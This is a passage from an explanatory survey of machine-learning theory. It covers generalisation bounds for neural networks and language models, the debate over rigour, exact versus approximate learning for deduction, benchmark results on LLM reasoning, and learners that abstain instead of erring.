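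A test set gives this guarantee only if nobody has used it to choose the system. Suppose a developer prepares 1,000 versions of a system, runs them all on the same 10,000 examples and reports the best. The guarantee must now cover 1,000 hypotheses, so the margin grows from 1.2 points to 2.2. György and colleagues describe a more complicated process in the development of language models. Developers test a model on a growing collection of benchmarks, add training data wherever it does badly, retrain it and test again. A benchmark that has guided the choice of training data is no longer an independent test of the model.

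### Why classical bounds failed for neural networks

A test set measures how well a network generalises, but it doesn't explain why. Theorists wanted a bound that they could calculate from the network and its training data, but the classical bounds were far too loose to be useful for large networks. For example, a network with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters might learn to classify 50,000 training images without a mistake. There are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible networks of this size, so ln|H| is about 36.6 million. Rearranged to give the error rate, the finite-class bound guarantees only that the error is below about 73,000%. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing.

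More refined theories replace the count of hypotheses with a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it is 20 for the inspector's rules. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the class can fit labels assigned at random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained real networks on random labels in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

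They trained a network of the size just described, a small version of the Inception design, on CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. With the true labels, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. They then gave each training image a random label and trained the same network in the same way. It again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. A larger network fitted 95.20% of the labels on about a million ImageNet photographs, which were randomly labelled from 1,000 categories.

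A bound that depends only on the kind of network and the number of images is the same for both CIFAR10 runs. In the run with random labels, accuracy fell by 90 points between training and test, so no such bound can guarantee a smaller gap for the run with true labels. The usual remedies for overfitting did not explain the difference either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off explicit ones such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters, the network still generalised well on true labels.

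The puzzle was older than the experiment, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces it to papers by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998. Engineers had less reason to worry about it, since a test set measures a network's accuracy whether or not anyone can explain the result. If nobody had used the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images to design the network, its 85.75% accuracy on them would support a guarantee, with 95% confidence, of at least 84.5% accuracy.

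### Bounds that beat guessing

Theorists made progress by basing the bound on the complexity of the trained network instead of that of its whole class. Before seeing the data, they assign each possible hypothesis a probability, with higher probabilities for those that have shorter descriptions. If the trained network compresses to C bits, then C × ln 2 replaces ln|H|, apart from a small correction. The true error rate is then at most the training error plus √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n). For a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and learns from 100,000 examples, the added term is about 6 percentage points, however many parameters the uncompressed network has. PAC-Bayes theory generalises this idea, and in 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used it to calculate a non-vacuous bound for a small network with random noise in its parameters.

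Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) published the first such bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one example and had to compress the models so severely that the models wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead counted each token (a word or piece of a word), which gave them 1.2 trillion examples and let them obtain bounds for usable models. They guaranteed that LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time. The limit for the 70-billion-parameter version was 58.26%, even though the larger model predicts better. The bound includes a penalty for the space a model takes up. At two bits per parameter, the larger model takes up about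 ten times as much space, so its penalty is roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend when the amount of training text grows in step with the model. The paper bounds the average loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In a typical case, the bound is about 1.8 above the training loss of 2, while guessing would give a loss of about 11.

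These guarantees are narrow. The 2024 bound covers only new draws of the next token within passages the model trained on, not new passages. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits the loss on single tokens but does not guarantee the quality of generated text. A non-vacuous bound can also be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37.

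The 2026 bounds of Zhu and colleagues are closer to what users care about, because they limit how often whole answers are wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They did this in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with at least 438,000 problems in each. They then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate the result, allowing only a tiny, coarsely rounded change from the original, and only that change counts towards C.

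The copies kept 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. The certificate gives a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on each copy's accuracy on new problems from the same distribution. The bound is 6 to 11 points below the copy's measured accuracy and, in every subject, 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the training taught the model something that carries over to new problems. The certificate does not guarantee that any single answer is correct, and Zhu and colleagues note that it fails if the distribution shifts and that nobody has shown the method to work on much larger models. The calculation also assumes that the original model was fixed before the training problems were drawn, so it would be invalid if pretraining had included some of them.

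Most such bounds still apply only to specially compressed or altered models. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) avoid this limitation by training a simpler substitute that has its own guarantee. They then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. If the substitute errs on at most 8% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 11%. They tested the method on networks up to the size of GPT-2.

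An ordinary test set is usually better for someone who only wants to know how reliable a model is. With 4,096 fresh problems, it would give a margin of about 2 points at the same confidence, without any compression. The newer bounds are useful when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, and as evidence about why networks generalise.

### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht, who also worked on the random-label experiment. Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists had made real discoveries by trial and error, and Rahimi thought machine learning was full of tricks that worked for reasons nobody understood.

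In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI laboratory, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also blamed the preference for "provable" methods for the field's neglect of neural networks for more than ten years, since training a network came with no guarantee of finding the best parameters. He compared that preference to looking for lost keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

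The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that the problem was teaching, since newcomers could not see why designs worked, and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems". Rahimi and Recht clarified in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, and the random-label experiment is a good example. They also withdrew part of one example from the talk, in which a change in rounding had broken a colleague's model. The cause turned out to be an ordinary bug in which the software had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1.

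The best-known complaint about rigour in machine learning did not demand guarantees, and neither Rahimi nor LeCun proposed withholding a method until someone had proved a bound on its errors. This is evidence about only a few prominent researchers, but it fits what practitioners did. They kept building larger networks through years when every available bound for those networks was vacuous. LeCun's account of the earlier period suggests that theorems once guided researchers' choice of method. But he was defending networks he had helped to invent, and small data sets and slow computers also limited the networks of that period.

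Practitioners do rely on one piece of theory, the argument for why a held-out test is informative, though few calculate the test's margin of error. Some researchers thought practitioners relied too heavily on such tests. MindBlog (2018) quotes a press report on the dispute in which Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind said that a paper was more likely to be published for beating a benchmark than for explaining how the software works. *Beyond Statistical Learning*, which Szepesvári wrote with three co-authors seven years later, argues that a good average score is the wrong goal for deductive reasoning.

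## Does reasoning require a learner that is right on every input?

A learner with a good average score can still make errors that matter in deduction, because one false step can make everything after it false. György and colleagues conclude that researchers who want a learned system to reason should aim for exact learning, which requires a hypothesis that is right on every possible input. Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, has argued since 2000 for instead letting learned rules stay approximate and limiting how far their errors can add up when a system combines them.

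György and colleagues think exactness is a reasonable goal for deduction, although it would be hopeless for image recognition. Only examples define what a photograph of a cat looks like, so nobody can expect a learner to be right about photographs unlike any it has seen. In deduction, the rules determine the right answer to every well-formed problem, including problems nobody has posed yet. The developers of a general-purpose system also don't know which problems its users will bring, so they have no distribution to average over.

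Write ℓ(h, x) for the loss of a hypothesis h on an input x, which is 1 if h gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Statistical learning tries to minimise the average loss under a distribution D,

L_D(h) = E[ℓ(h, x)], with x drawn from D,

which is the error rate of PAC learning. Exact learning tries to minimise the worst-case loss,

L*(h) = max ℓ(h, x), over all inputs x.

L*(h) is 1 if h gets any input wrong and 0 otherwise. It equals h's highest error rate across all distributions, because a distribution can consist entirely of inputs that h gets wrong. An exact learner therefore needs no assumption about which distribution its inputs come from. György and colleagues present this as a precise version of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed but, unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn, they think a neural network might achieve it.

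### Two rules that almost always agree

Their main example shows how much the two goals can differ. The input is a string of 100 bits that encodes two 50-bit numbers, left and right. One rule answers yes if left is greater than or equal to right, and the other only if left is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens on a fraction 2^(−d/2) of d-bit strings, or about one in 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

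The problem is otherwise easy. Both rules are linear because each gives every bit its place value, counts the left half as positive and the right half as negative, and compares the total with zero. Each rule answers yes about half the time, and uniformly random examples favour no part of the input space. There are fewer than 2^10,000 linear rules on 100 bits, so by the finite-class formula about 693,000 random examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. But to tell which of the two rules is right, a learner needs an example of a tie, which takes about 10¹⁵ examples on average, or about 36 years at a million examples a second.

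To derive the general lower bound, let p be the probability that two rules disagree on a random input. The chance that n random examples all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np, so it is at least 1/2 when n is no more than 1/(2p). When they all miss it, the examples are the same under both rules, so the learner responds in the same way to both and is wrong for at least one. It therefore fails with probability at least 1/4 for at least one of the rules. In the example, this holds for any learner with fewer than about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ examples.

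A program that ignores its data and always returns "greater than or equal" will succeed whenever that is the right rule. György and colleagues rule out this exception for symmetric learners, which initially treat certain versions of a problem alike. Swapping the two halves of every string, and also swapping the labels yes and no, turns "greater than or equal" into "greater". The two rules are therefore equally hard for a learner that treats all positions alike and both labels alike, and it needs an enormous sample for either. This applies to the multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, when gradient descent trains it. Transformers, the networks behind language models, treat positions differently, but a similar argument applies because they initially treat all symbols alike. Exchanging every 0 and 1 in the input, along with the labels, also turns one rule into the other.

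A learner can make much worse mistakes than getting ties wrong and still score well. Suppose it compares only the first twenty bits of each number. On random strings it errs less than once in a million. But if both numbers are below a billion, their first twenty bits are all zeros. The learner then treats every pair as a tie and is right about half the time. Researchers call such a rule a statistical shortcut. György and colleagues use the term when a learner's worst-case loss is as bad as guessing. Their theorem implies that on some problems, no learner with a realistic number of random examples can avoid a shortcut.

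The theorem applies to learning from random labelled examples, but language models learn from text written by people, who mention ties. A user can also tell a model which rule to apply. So the figure of 10¹⁵ is not an estimate of how much text a language model needs to learn to compare numbers. The example does show that a learner can score almost perfectly on random tests without having learned the correct rule.

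### Choosing the examples and asking questions

A teacher who knows the right rule can choose more efficient examples than random ones. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier can learn any linear rule on d bits exactly from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, so 202 are enough for 100 bits. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

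A teaching set has to suit its learner. György and colleagues expect that the same 202 examples would teach a multilayer perceptron very little, because it can represent many other rules that also fit them. The more rules a learner can represent, the more examples the teacher needs to exclude the wrong ones. Ordinary training methods can also be an obstacle. The paper cites Guy Van den Broeck's finding that a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly could lose that solution when trained further on examples of the same problem.

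A learner can also choose its own examples by asking questions. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds of question, two of which became standard:

- A membership query asks whether one particular input belongs to the concept. If the concept is "the first poker hand beats the second", the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete rule. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, an input that the proposed rule gets wrong.

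The factory inspector from the discussion of PAC learning requires some of twenty checks and ignores the rest. To learn whether check 1 matters, a program can present a machine that fails only that check and ask whether the inspector would pass it. If so, the inspector ignores check 1. Twenty such questions, one per check, identify the rule exactly, whereas the PAC guarantee required about 1,690 random examples. With equivalence queries alone, the program first proposes that all twenty checks matter, and each counterexample removes at least one of them, so the program needs at most 21 proposals.

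Some concepts are harder to learn. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible records passes, like a password, Angluin proved that a learner that can ask membership queries and propose single records may need 1,048,575 questions. Equivalence queries also require someone who can confirm that a rule is correct on every record. Angluin doubted that a human expert could always do this and suggested replacing each equivalence query with random tests. For an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the first proposal would need about 370 tests, and each later one about 70 more than the one before. The learner then has only a PAC guarantee, because random tests can miss a rare counterexample.

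Another remedy is to change what the network learns. György and colleagues used the reasoning problems on which networks' accuracy had dropped to chance when the distribution changed. Each problem consists of facts, rules such as "if frail then grumpy", and a question. The problems come from two generators. The first samples rules and facts at random and then computes what follows from them. The second assigns truth values first and then samples rules consistent with those values. They trained a transformer on problems from the first generator, with each step of the deduction written out. It correctly answered all the test problems from that generator and 99.9% of those from the other.

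That result is far better than chance, but the paper notes that it is not exact. With 2,048 test problems of each kind, 99.9% corresponds to about two mistakes. By the rule of three, even the perfect score shows only that the error rate on problems from the first generator is probably below 0.15%.

### Objections to exact learning

One objection to György and colleagues' proposal is that existing methods already work. Larger models and more benchmarks have brought advances that few people expected, and developers may eventually remove every mistake that matters in practice. György and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they argue that as societies give AI systems more power, even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe. That is a good reason to require a very low error rate in dangerous uses, but a weaker reason to require zero, since even aviation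 standards allow failure rates above zero. The case for exactness is stronger where someone may deliberately search for inputs that a system gets wrong, because a low average error rate then gives little protection.

It is also very hard to confirm that a learner has succeeded. Testing a network on every pair of 50-bit numbers would take about 10³⁰ trials, and problems in ordinary language can be reworded endlessly. The paper argues that a goal can guide research even when nobody can confirm that a particular system has reached it. It suggests fixed output formats, tests on several different distributions, programs that search for inputs on which a model fails, and formal verification. This justifies exact learning as a research direction, but a customer who needs assurance about a particular system gets it only if formal verification succeeds.

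Other critics would leave the deduction to a symbolic program and use learning only to guide its search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, works this way. Bad guidance may slow such a system down but cannot make it break the rules. György and colleagues agree, but note that the input must already be in symbols. If it is in English, a learned translator must first put it into symbols without error. They report that one 2025 system for mathematics translated correctly into formal language 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar ones. Those figures are from an early system, but any translation error can still lead to a correct solution to the wrong problem.

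### Valiant's alternative

Valiant's *Robust logics* (2000) introduced Robust Logic, a method for reasoning with rules that a system has learned from examples, "without the need for a globally knowledgeable and consistent programmer". The rules need to hold only approximately, so the method avoids the demand for faultless premises that was a problem for McCarthy's advice taker.

Valiant's *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) restates the method for language models. In its example, Bob insults Joe, and Sue likes Joe. A system might have learned that if x insults y and z likes y, then z takes revenge on x. Standard logic would treat this as an implication without exceptions. Robust Logic makes it part of an approximate equivalence, which lists several circumstances that lead to revenge and has to predict with high probability both when revenge happens and when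 it doesn't.

Suppose that this rule is 90% accurate, and so is a second rule, that people avoid anyone who has taken revenge on them. From the scene, the system concludes that Bob will avoid Sue. Each rule fails in at most 10% of scenes, so both rules, and therefore the conclusion, hold in at least 80%. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) states the general result that if rules with error rates ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ together entail a conclusion, the conclusion fails with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. The steps can use any sound rule of inference, and the errors need not be independent. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) extends this approach from simple true-or-false statements to a logic with objects and relations.

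Over ten steps, the guarantee depends heavily on the accuracy of each rule.

| Accuracy of each rule | Guaranteed after 2 steps | Guaranteed after 10 steps | After 10 steps, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 35% |
| 98% | 96% | 80% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 99% |

Ten rules that are each 90% accurate may never all hold at once, so a conclusion that depends on all ten has no guarantee of being correct. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of scene and each rule fails on a different kind. Each rule is then 90% accurate, but every scene breaks one of the rules. Juba proved that, without further knowledge of the distribution, no one can improve on the bound obtained by adding the rules' error rates.

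However, more accurate rules can be learned from a manageable number of examples. To guarantee 99% over ten steps, each rule needs an error rate of at most 0.1%. If each rule is as complex as the inspector's, and the ten rules share the 5% risk of an unlucky sample, the finite-class formula requires about 19,200 examples per rule instead of 1,690. The number of examples per rule grows a little faster than the length of the chain. By contrast, learning a rule exactly from random examples can require a number of examples that doubles with every two bits of input, as it does for comparing two numbers.

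Robust Logic keeps the main weakness of PAC learning, a guarantee that holds only for a distribution. A system that learned "greater" instead of "greater or equal" from random strings could use that rule in a million steps and still keep the guaranteed error rate to about one in a billion, but it would be wrong every time a user asked about two equal numbers. Chaining increases the dependence on a distribution, because each conclusion becomes part of the scene to which the next rule applies. Valiant assumes that the rules stay accurate as the scene changes, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this for a particular body of text.

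The 2026 proposal is a way to make such rules learnable inside a language model. Before training, a program analyses the text and attaches extra tokens to each word to show its relations to other words. In the example, Bob's name gets a token for "the one who insults" and Joe's gets one for "the one insulted". Valiant shows that a large group of Robust Logic rules then become simple formulas that connect short lists of conditions with "or". Such formulas are PAC learnable as long as the lists stay below a fixed length.

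Valiant's proof covers only scenes in which each relation occurs once. If Sue likes Joe and Joan likes Bill, the formula can wrongly predict that Joan will take revenge too, because the extra tokens don't record who likes whom. He answers that a real network would learn some other function, which tests on real text would have to confirm.

The paper reports no such tests. Valiant mentions an earlier small-scale experiment in which chaining learned rules improved predictions of missing words, but that experiment used a different encoding. He leaves open whether the formulas needed for real language are short enough to learn, how accurate the analysis of the text has to be, and whether one network can learn several rules that build on each other. He also hopes the new encoding will save energy, but nobody has measured whether it does. The proposal shows that a useful class of rules is learnable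 in principle, but it has not yet shown that a language model trained this way would reason better.

### How language models score on deductive tasks

György and colleagues supported their argument with a list of language model failures from 2023 to 2025. The models made mistakes in counting, in simple codes that shift each letter along the alphabet, and in elementary word problems about families. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 solved 0.6% of travel-planning problems. György and colleagues acknowledged that newer models often solved problems that older ones had failed, but observed that people kept finding new failures of the same kind.

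Planning is the clearest case of a failure that developers have largely overcome. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, without giving them access to other software. A task counted as solved only if a checking program accepted the plan. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, given half an hour per task, solved 234.

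Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, a change that earlier models had failed to handle. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, though GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the new names, so memory may have helped with those. On the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it had with the original names.

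*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash succeeded unaided on about 97% of problems in PlanBench, an older and easier set of planning problems. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 77% unaided and 92% with a conventional planner.

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. D'Avila Garcez's calculation, which assumed 99% accuracy at each step, puts the chance of getting that many steps right at about three in 100 million, so it describes these models poorly. The plan was for moving an elevator, where steps are repetitive and easy, and a model can correct a mistake before it answers. In 2026 AI systems also wrote long mathematical proofs that proof assistants accepted.

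Despite these results, the models are not sound. A conventional planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but a language model may return a plan that fails, so Corrêa and colleagues used the checking program. The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which often finished in seconds on a single processor.

New failures have also appeared, as György and colleagues expected. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight models on short programs of facts and rules in the logic language Prolog. The models had to say whether a given statement followed from the program. Half the statements did, so guessing would score 50%. The programs varied in depth, which is the number of rules in the longest line of reasoning. All the models did well at depths up to about five, where earlier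 tests of this kind had stopped. Beyond a depth of ten, most of them approached chance. GPT-5.5, the best model, did well until a depth of 16 and fell to 67% at 20.

Deeper problems were also longer, reaching about 62,000 tokens, so depth was not the only difficulty. A separate test of four open models kept the length at about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth. Average accuracy fell from 86% when the answer was a listed fact to 68% at a depth of ten. The same models had found listed facts 99% of the time in a text of only 133 tokens. Some failures may also reflect limits on how much the models could write before answering, which the Qwen3.5 models often reached.

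The models' explanations were less reliable than their answers. At a depth of 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements to be unprovable but identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. As the problems got harder, several models increasingly answered "unprovable" to everything. A correct answer with a wrong reason raises the average score, but it is no evidence that the model has learned the rule.

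*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly by asking each question in two logically equivalent versions. On chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom, GPT-5 scored at least 94% up to a length of 128. At a length of 1,024, it scored 76% and gave the same answer to both versions only 67% of the time, whereas an exact learner would always give the same answer to both.

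Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and newer ones may do better. So far, accuracy on problems of a given size has risen quickly from one generation to the next, but people continue to find larger problems on which it falls. This fits György and colleagues' claim that good scores do not establish exactness. It does not show that developers need exact learning to make further progress, since the gains in planning came without it. It also does not test Robust Logic, because none of these models keeps a list of rules with measured error rates that one could add up.

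For many of these tasks, a model can leave the deduction to another program. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest of Al-Negheimish and colleagues' problems in half a second. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) applies the same idea to logic puzzles in English about who lives in which house and what each person owns. The best unaided model on the public leaderboard in June 2026, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, solved 91.7% of the puzzles. A 24-billion-parameter model solved 97.9% by translating the clues for a symbolic solver and correcting its translation after feedback.

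## Can a learner avoid errors by declining to answer?

An exact learner must answer every question correctly, but a learner that may say "I don't know" can stop making errors long before it has learned the whole rule. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces says "yes" only when the true answer is yes and "no" only when the true answer is no. Valiant's original version of PAC learning guaranteed only that "yes" answers were correct. A program that always says "I don't know" is reliable, so Rivest and Sloan also required usefulness, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution.

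### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps every hypothesis in its class that fits the examples so far, a set known as the version space. If all of these hypotheses give the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains.

This learner never errs if the true rule is in the class and the labels are correct. The true rule then fits every example, so it is always in the version space. The learner answers only when every rule in the version space gives the same answer, so any answer it gives matches the true rule's.

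Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the correct answer is "yes" at or above some cutoff, say 0.6. The learner is given the form of this rule but not the cutoff. After 100 random examples, let a be the largest number labelled "no" and b the smallest labelled "yes". Every cutoff between a and b fits the examples, so the learner answers "no" up to a, "yes" from b upwards, and abstains in between. The nearest example on each side of the true cutoff is about 1/101 away on average, so the gap covers about 2/101, or 2%, of inputs on average. In 95% of samples it covers less than about 4.7%.

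A learner that had to answer every time could place its cutoff in the middle of the gap and be wrong on about 0.5% of inputs on average. Abstention replaces this 0.5% error rate with a 2% abstention rate. Abstention also removes a weakness of PAC learning, because only the abstention rate depends on the distribution. If later inputs all fall between 0.59 and 0.61, the abstaining learner may decline to answer most of them, but it still makes no mistakes.

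Abstention also helps in György and colleagues' example of comparing two 50-bit numbers. Before seeing any examples, a learner choosing only between the rules "greater" and "greater or equal" could answer correctly whenever the numbers differ and abstain when they are equal.

Rivest and Sloan wanted reliability so that a learner could build complicated rules out of simple ones. In their example, a teacher breaks a simplified tax definition of "dependent" into seven short lines, such as "under 19 or in college", and teaches one line per lesson. For each line, the learner keeps all the formulas that fit. In later lessons it discards any example on which the formulas for an earlier line disagree, so it uses only values that are certainly right. Errors therefore don't accumulate from lesson to lesson as they do in Valiant's Robust Logic, although abstentions can. The finished program might output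 "I don't know" for a great-great-great-granddaughter, but it would not misclassify her.

### When an opponent chooses the questions

In many uses, the learner's own behaviour affects which inputs it receives, so no fixed distribution describes them. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a stricter standard for this case, called KWIK after the paper's title. An opponent may choose the inputs, and the learner must answer correctly or abstain. It receives the right answer each time it abstains, and fewer total abstentions mean better performance.

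"Knows What It Knows" opens with the example of an agent that travels repeatedly from one place to another. The cost of each road is an unknown weighted sum of its three features. After one trip on the middle route, which cost 13, the agent has seen that features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and (1, 0, 0) cost 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations and put the top route at 14. An agent that trusts those weights will stay on the middle route forever, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner can work out by subtraction that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, but it answers "I don't know" for (0, 0, 1), a combination that occurs on the top route, which gives the agent a reason to try that route.

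For a finite class H without noise, the version-space method abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because it abstains only when two remaining candidates disagree, and the right answer then eliminates at least one of them. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. Ten patrons could fill these two roles in 90 ways, so the owner can learn to predict fights with at most 89 abstentions, even though 1,024 groups of patrons might turn up.

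The method fails badly on Angluin's password-like rule, which is true of a single string of n bits. The learner must abstain on each new string, so an opponent can show it every wrong string first and force 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions. A learner that may make one mistake never needs to abstain, because it can say "no" until it is wrong, and then it knows the string.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed that permitting a few mistakes helps with every finite class. With 1,048,576 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and how many predict "no" for each input. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,024 members, the learner gives the larger group's answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the mistake eliminates at least 1,024 hypotheses, so at most 1,024 such abstentions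 can occur. After the mistake, fewer than 1,024 hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish with the ordinary version-space method. In general, a learner permitted k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed, for 1,048,576 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

The learner in the last row never needs to abstain because it can always side with the majority of the version space, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of that space. Allowing one mistake instead of none reduces the number of abstentions by more than a million, so guaranteeing no mistakes can require far more abstentions than guaranteeing very few.

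For a cutoff that can be any number between 0 and 1, an opponent can force unlimited abstentions by always asking about a number inside the gap. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder setting, in which an opponent plants any number of inputs among random ones. The learner may abstain on planted inputs without penalty, but it isn't told which ones they are. If it knows the distribution of the random inputs, its mistakes and its abstentions on random inputs together grow no faster than d² log T over T rounds, where d is the VC dimension. The learner makes some mistakes because it sometimes answers a disputed question when it would learn a lot from an error.

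### How much can an error-free learner answer?

With random inputs, the main question is coverage, the share of inputs the learner answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no error-free learner can have higher coverage than the version-space method. Suppose a rival answers "yes" on an input where two surviving hypotheses disagree. The rival is wrong if the hypothesis that labels the input "no" is the true rule, and it could be, because it fits every example the rival has seen.

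For a finite class, Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, gives their bound on the abstention rate after m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(1/m)(0.693 × N + ln(1/δ)),

where N is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. The PAC bound contains the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas this one can contain the number itself. For the factory inspector's twenty checks, N is 1,048,576. To guarantee an abstention rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 72.7 million examples, compared with 1,690 for a 1% error rate. Some finite classes really do need about as many examples as the bound says, though others need far fewer.

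A learner can have to abstain more often when the class is infinite. Suppose it separates two groups of points with a straight line, and the points lie along two curved arcs, one for each group. However many examples the learner has seen, for any new point there is a line that fits all the examples but puts that point in the wrong group. To avoid all errors, the learner must therefore abstain on practically every new point, even though many lines separate the arcs perfectly.

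El-Yaniv and Wiener also found favourable cases. If the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the abstention rate for straight-line rules falls in proportion to 1/m, apart from factors that grow slowly with m but quickly with the number of dimensions. The learner can decide when to abstain without listing the infinitely many lines. It adds the new point to its examples, first labelled "yes" and then "no", and abstains if each version has a line that fits it.

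Most software that abstains instead calculates a confidence score and declines to answer when the score is low. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that this approach is not optimal for error-free learning, and a high score does not prove that the surviving hypotheses agree.

### When labels are wrong or the true rule is missing

The proof that the version-space learner never errs assumes that the labels are correct and that the true rule is in the learner's class, and both assumptions often fail in practice. With the true cutoff at 0.6, if the smallest example above it is 0.61 and is wrongly labelled "no", every surviving cutoff lies above 0.61. All of them classify 0.605 as "no", so the learner gives that answer, which is wrong. The learner can also err when the true rule is outside the class. If the right answer changes back to "no" above 0.99 and the sample contains no number that high, every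 surviving cutoff gives "yes" there, so the learner wrongly answers "yes".

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that under certain conditions on the noise, a learner can still match the best rule in its class on every question it answers, while abstaining less often as examples accumulate. The best rule may itself be wrong, so matching it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

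The method keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest, and answers when all of them agree. Under the formula Balsubramani gives, a learner of cutoffs with 100 examples and 95% confidence needs a margin of more than 100 percentage points, so it keeps every cutoff and abstains on everything, whereas the noise-free learner abstained on 2%. The margin falls to five points only after about 245,000 examples.

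When an opponent chooses the inputs, wrong labels can make some mistakes unavoidable. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) considered labels that may contradict the best rule on up to l inputs. They proved that, for some finite classes, the opponent can force any learner that abstains only finitely often to make at least l mistakes.

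Other researchers relaxed the guarantee in different ways:

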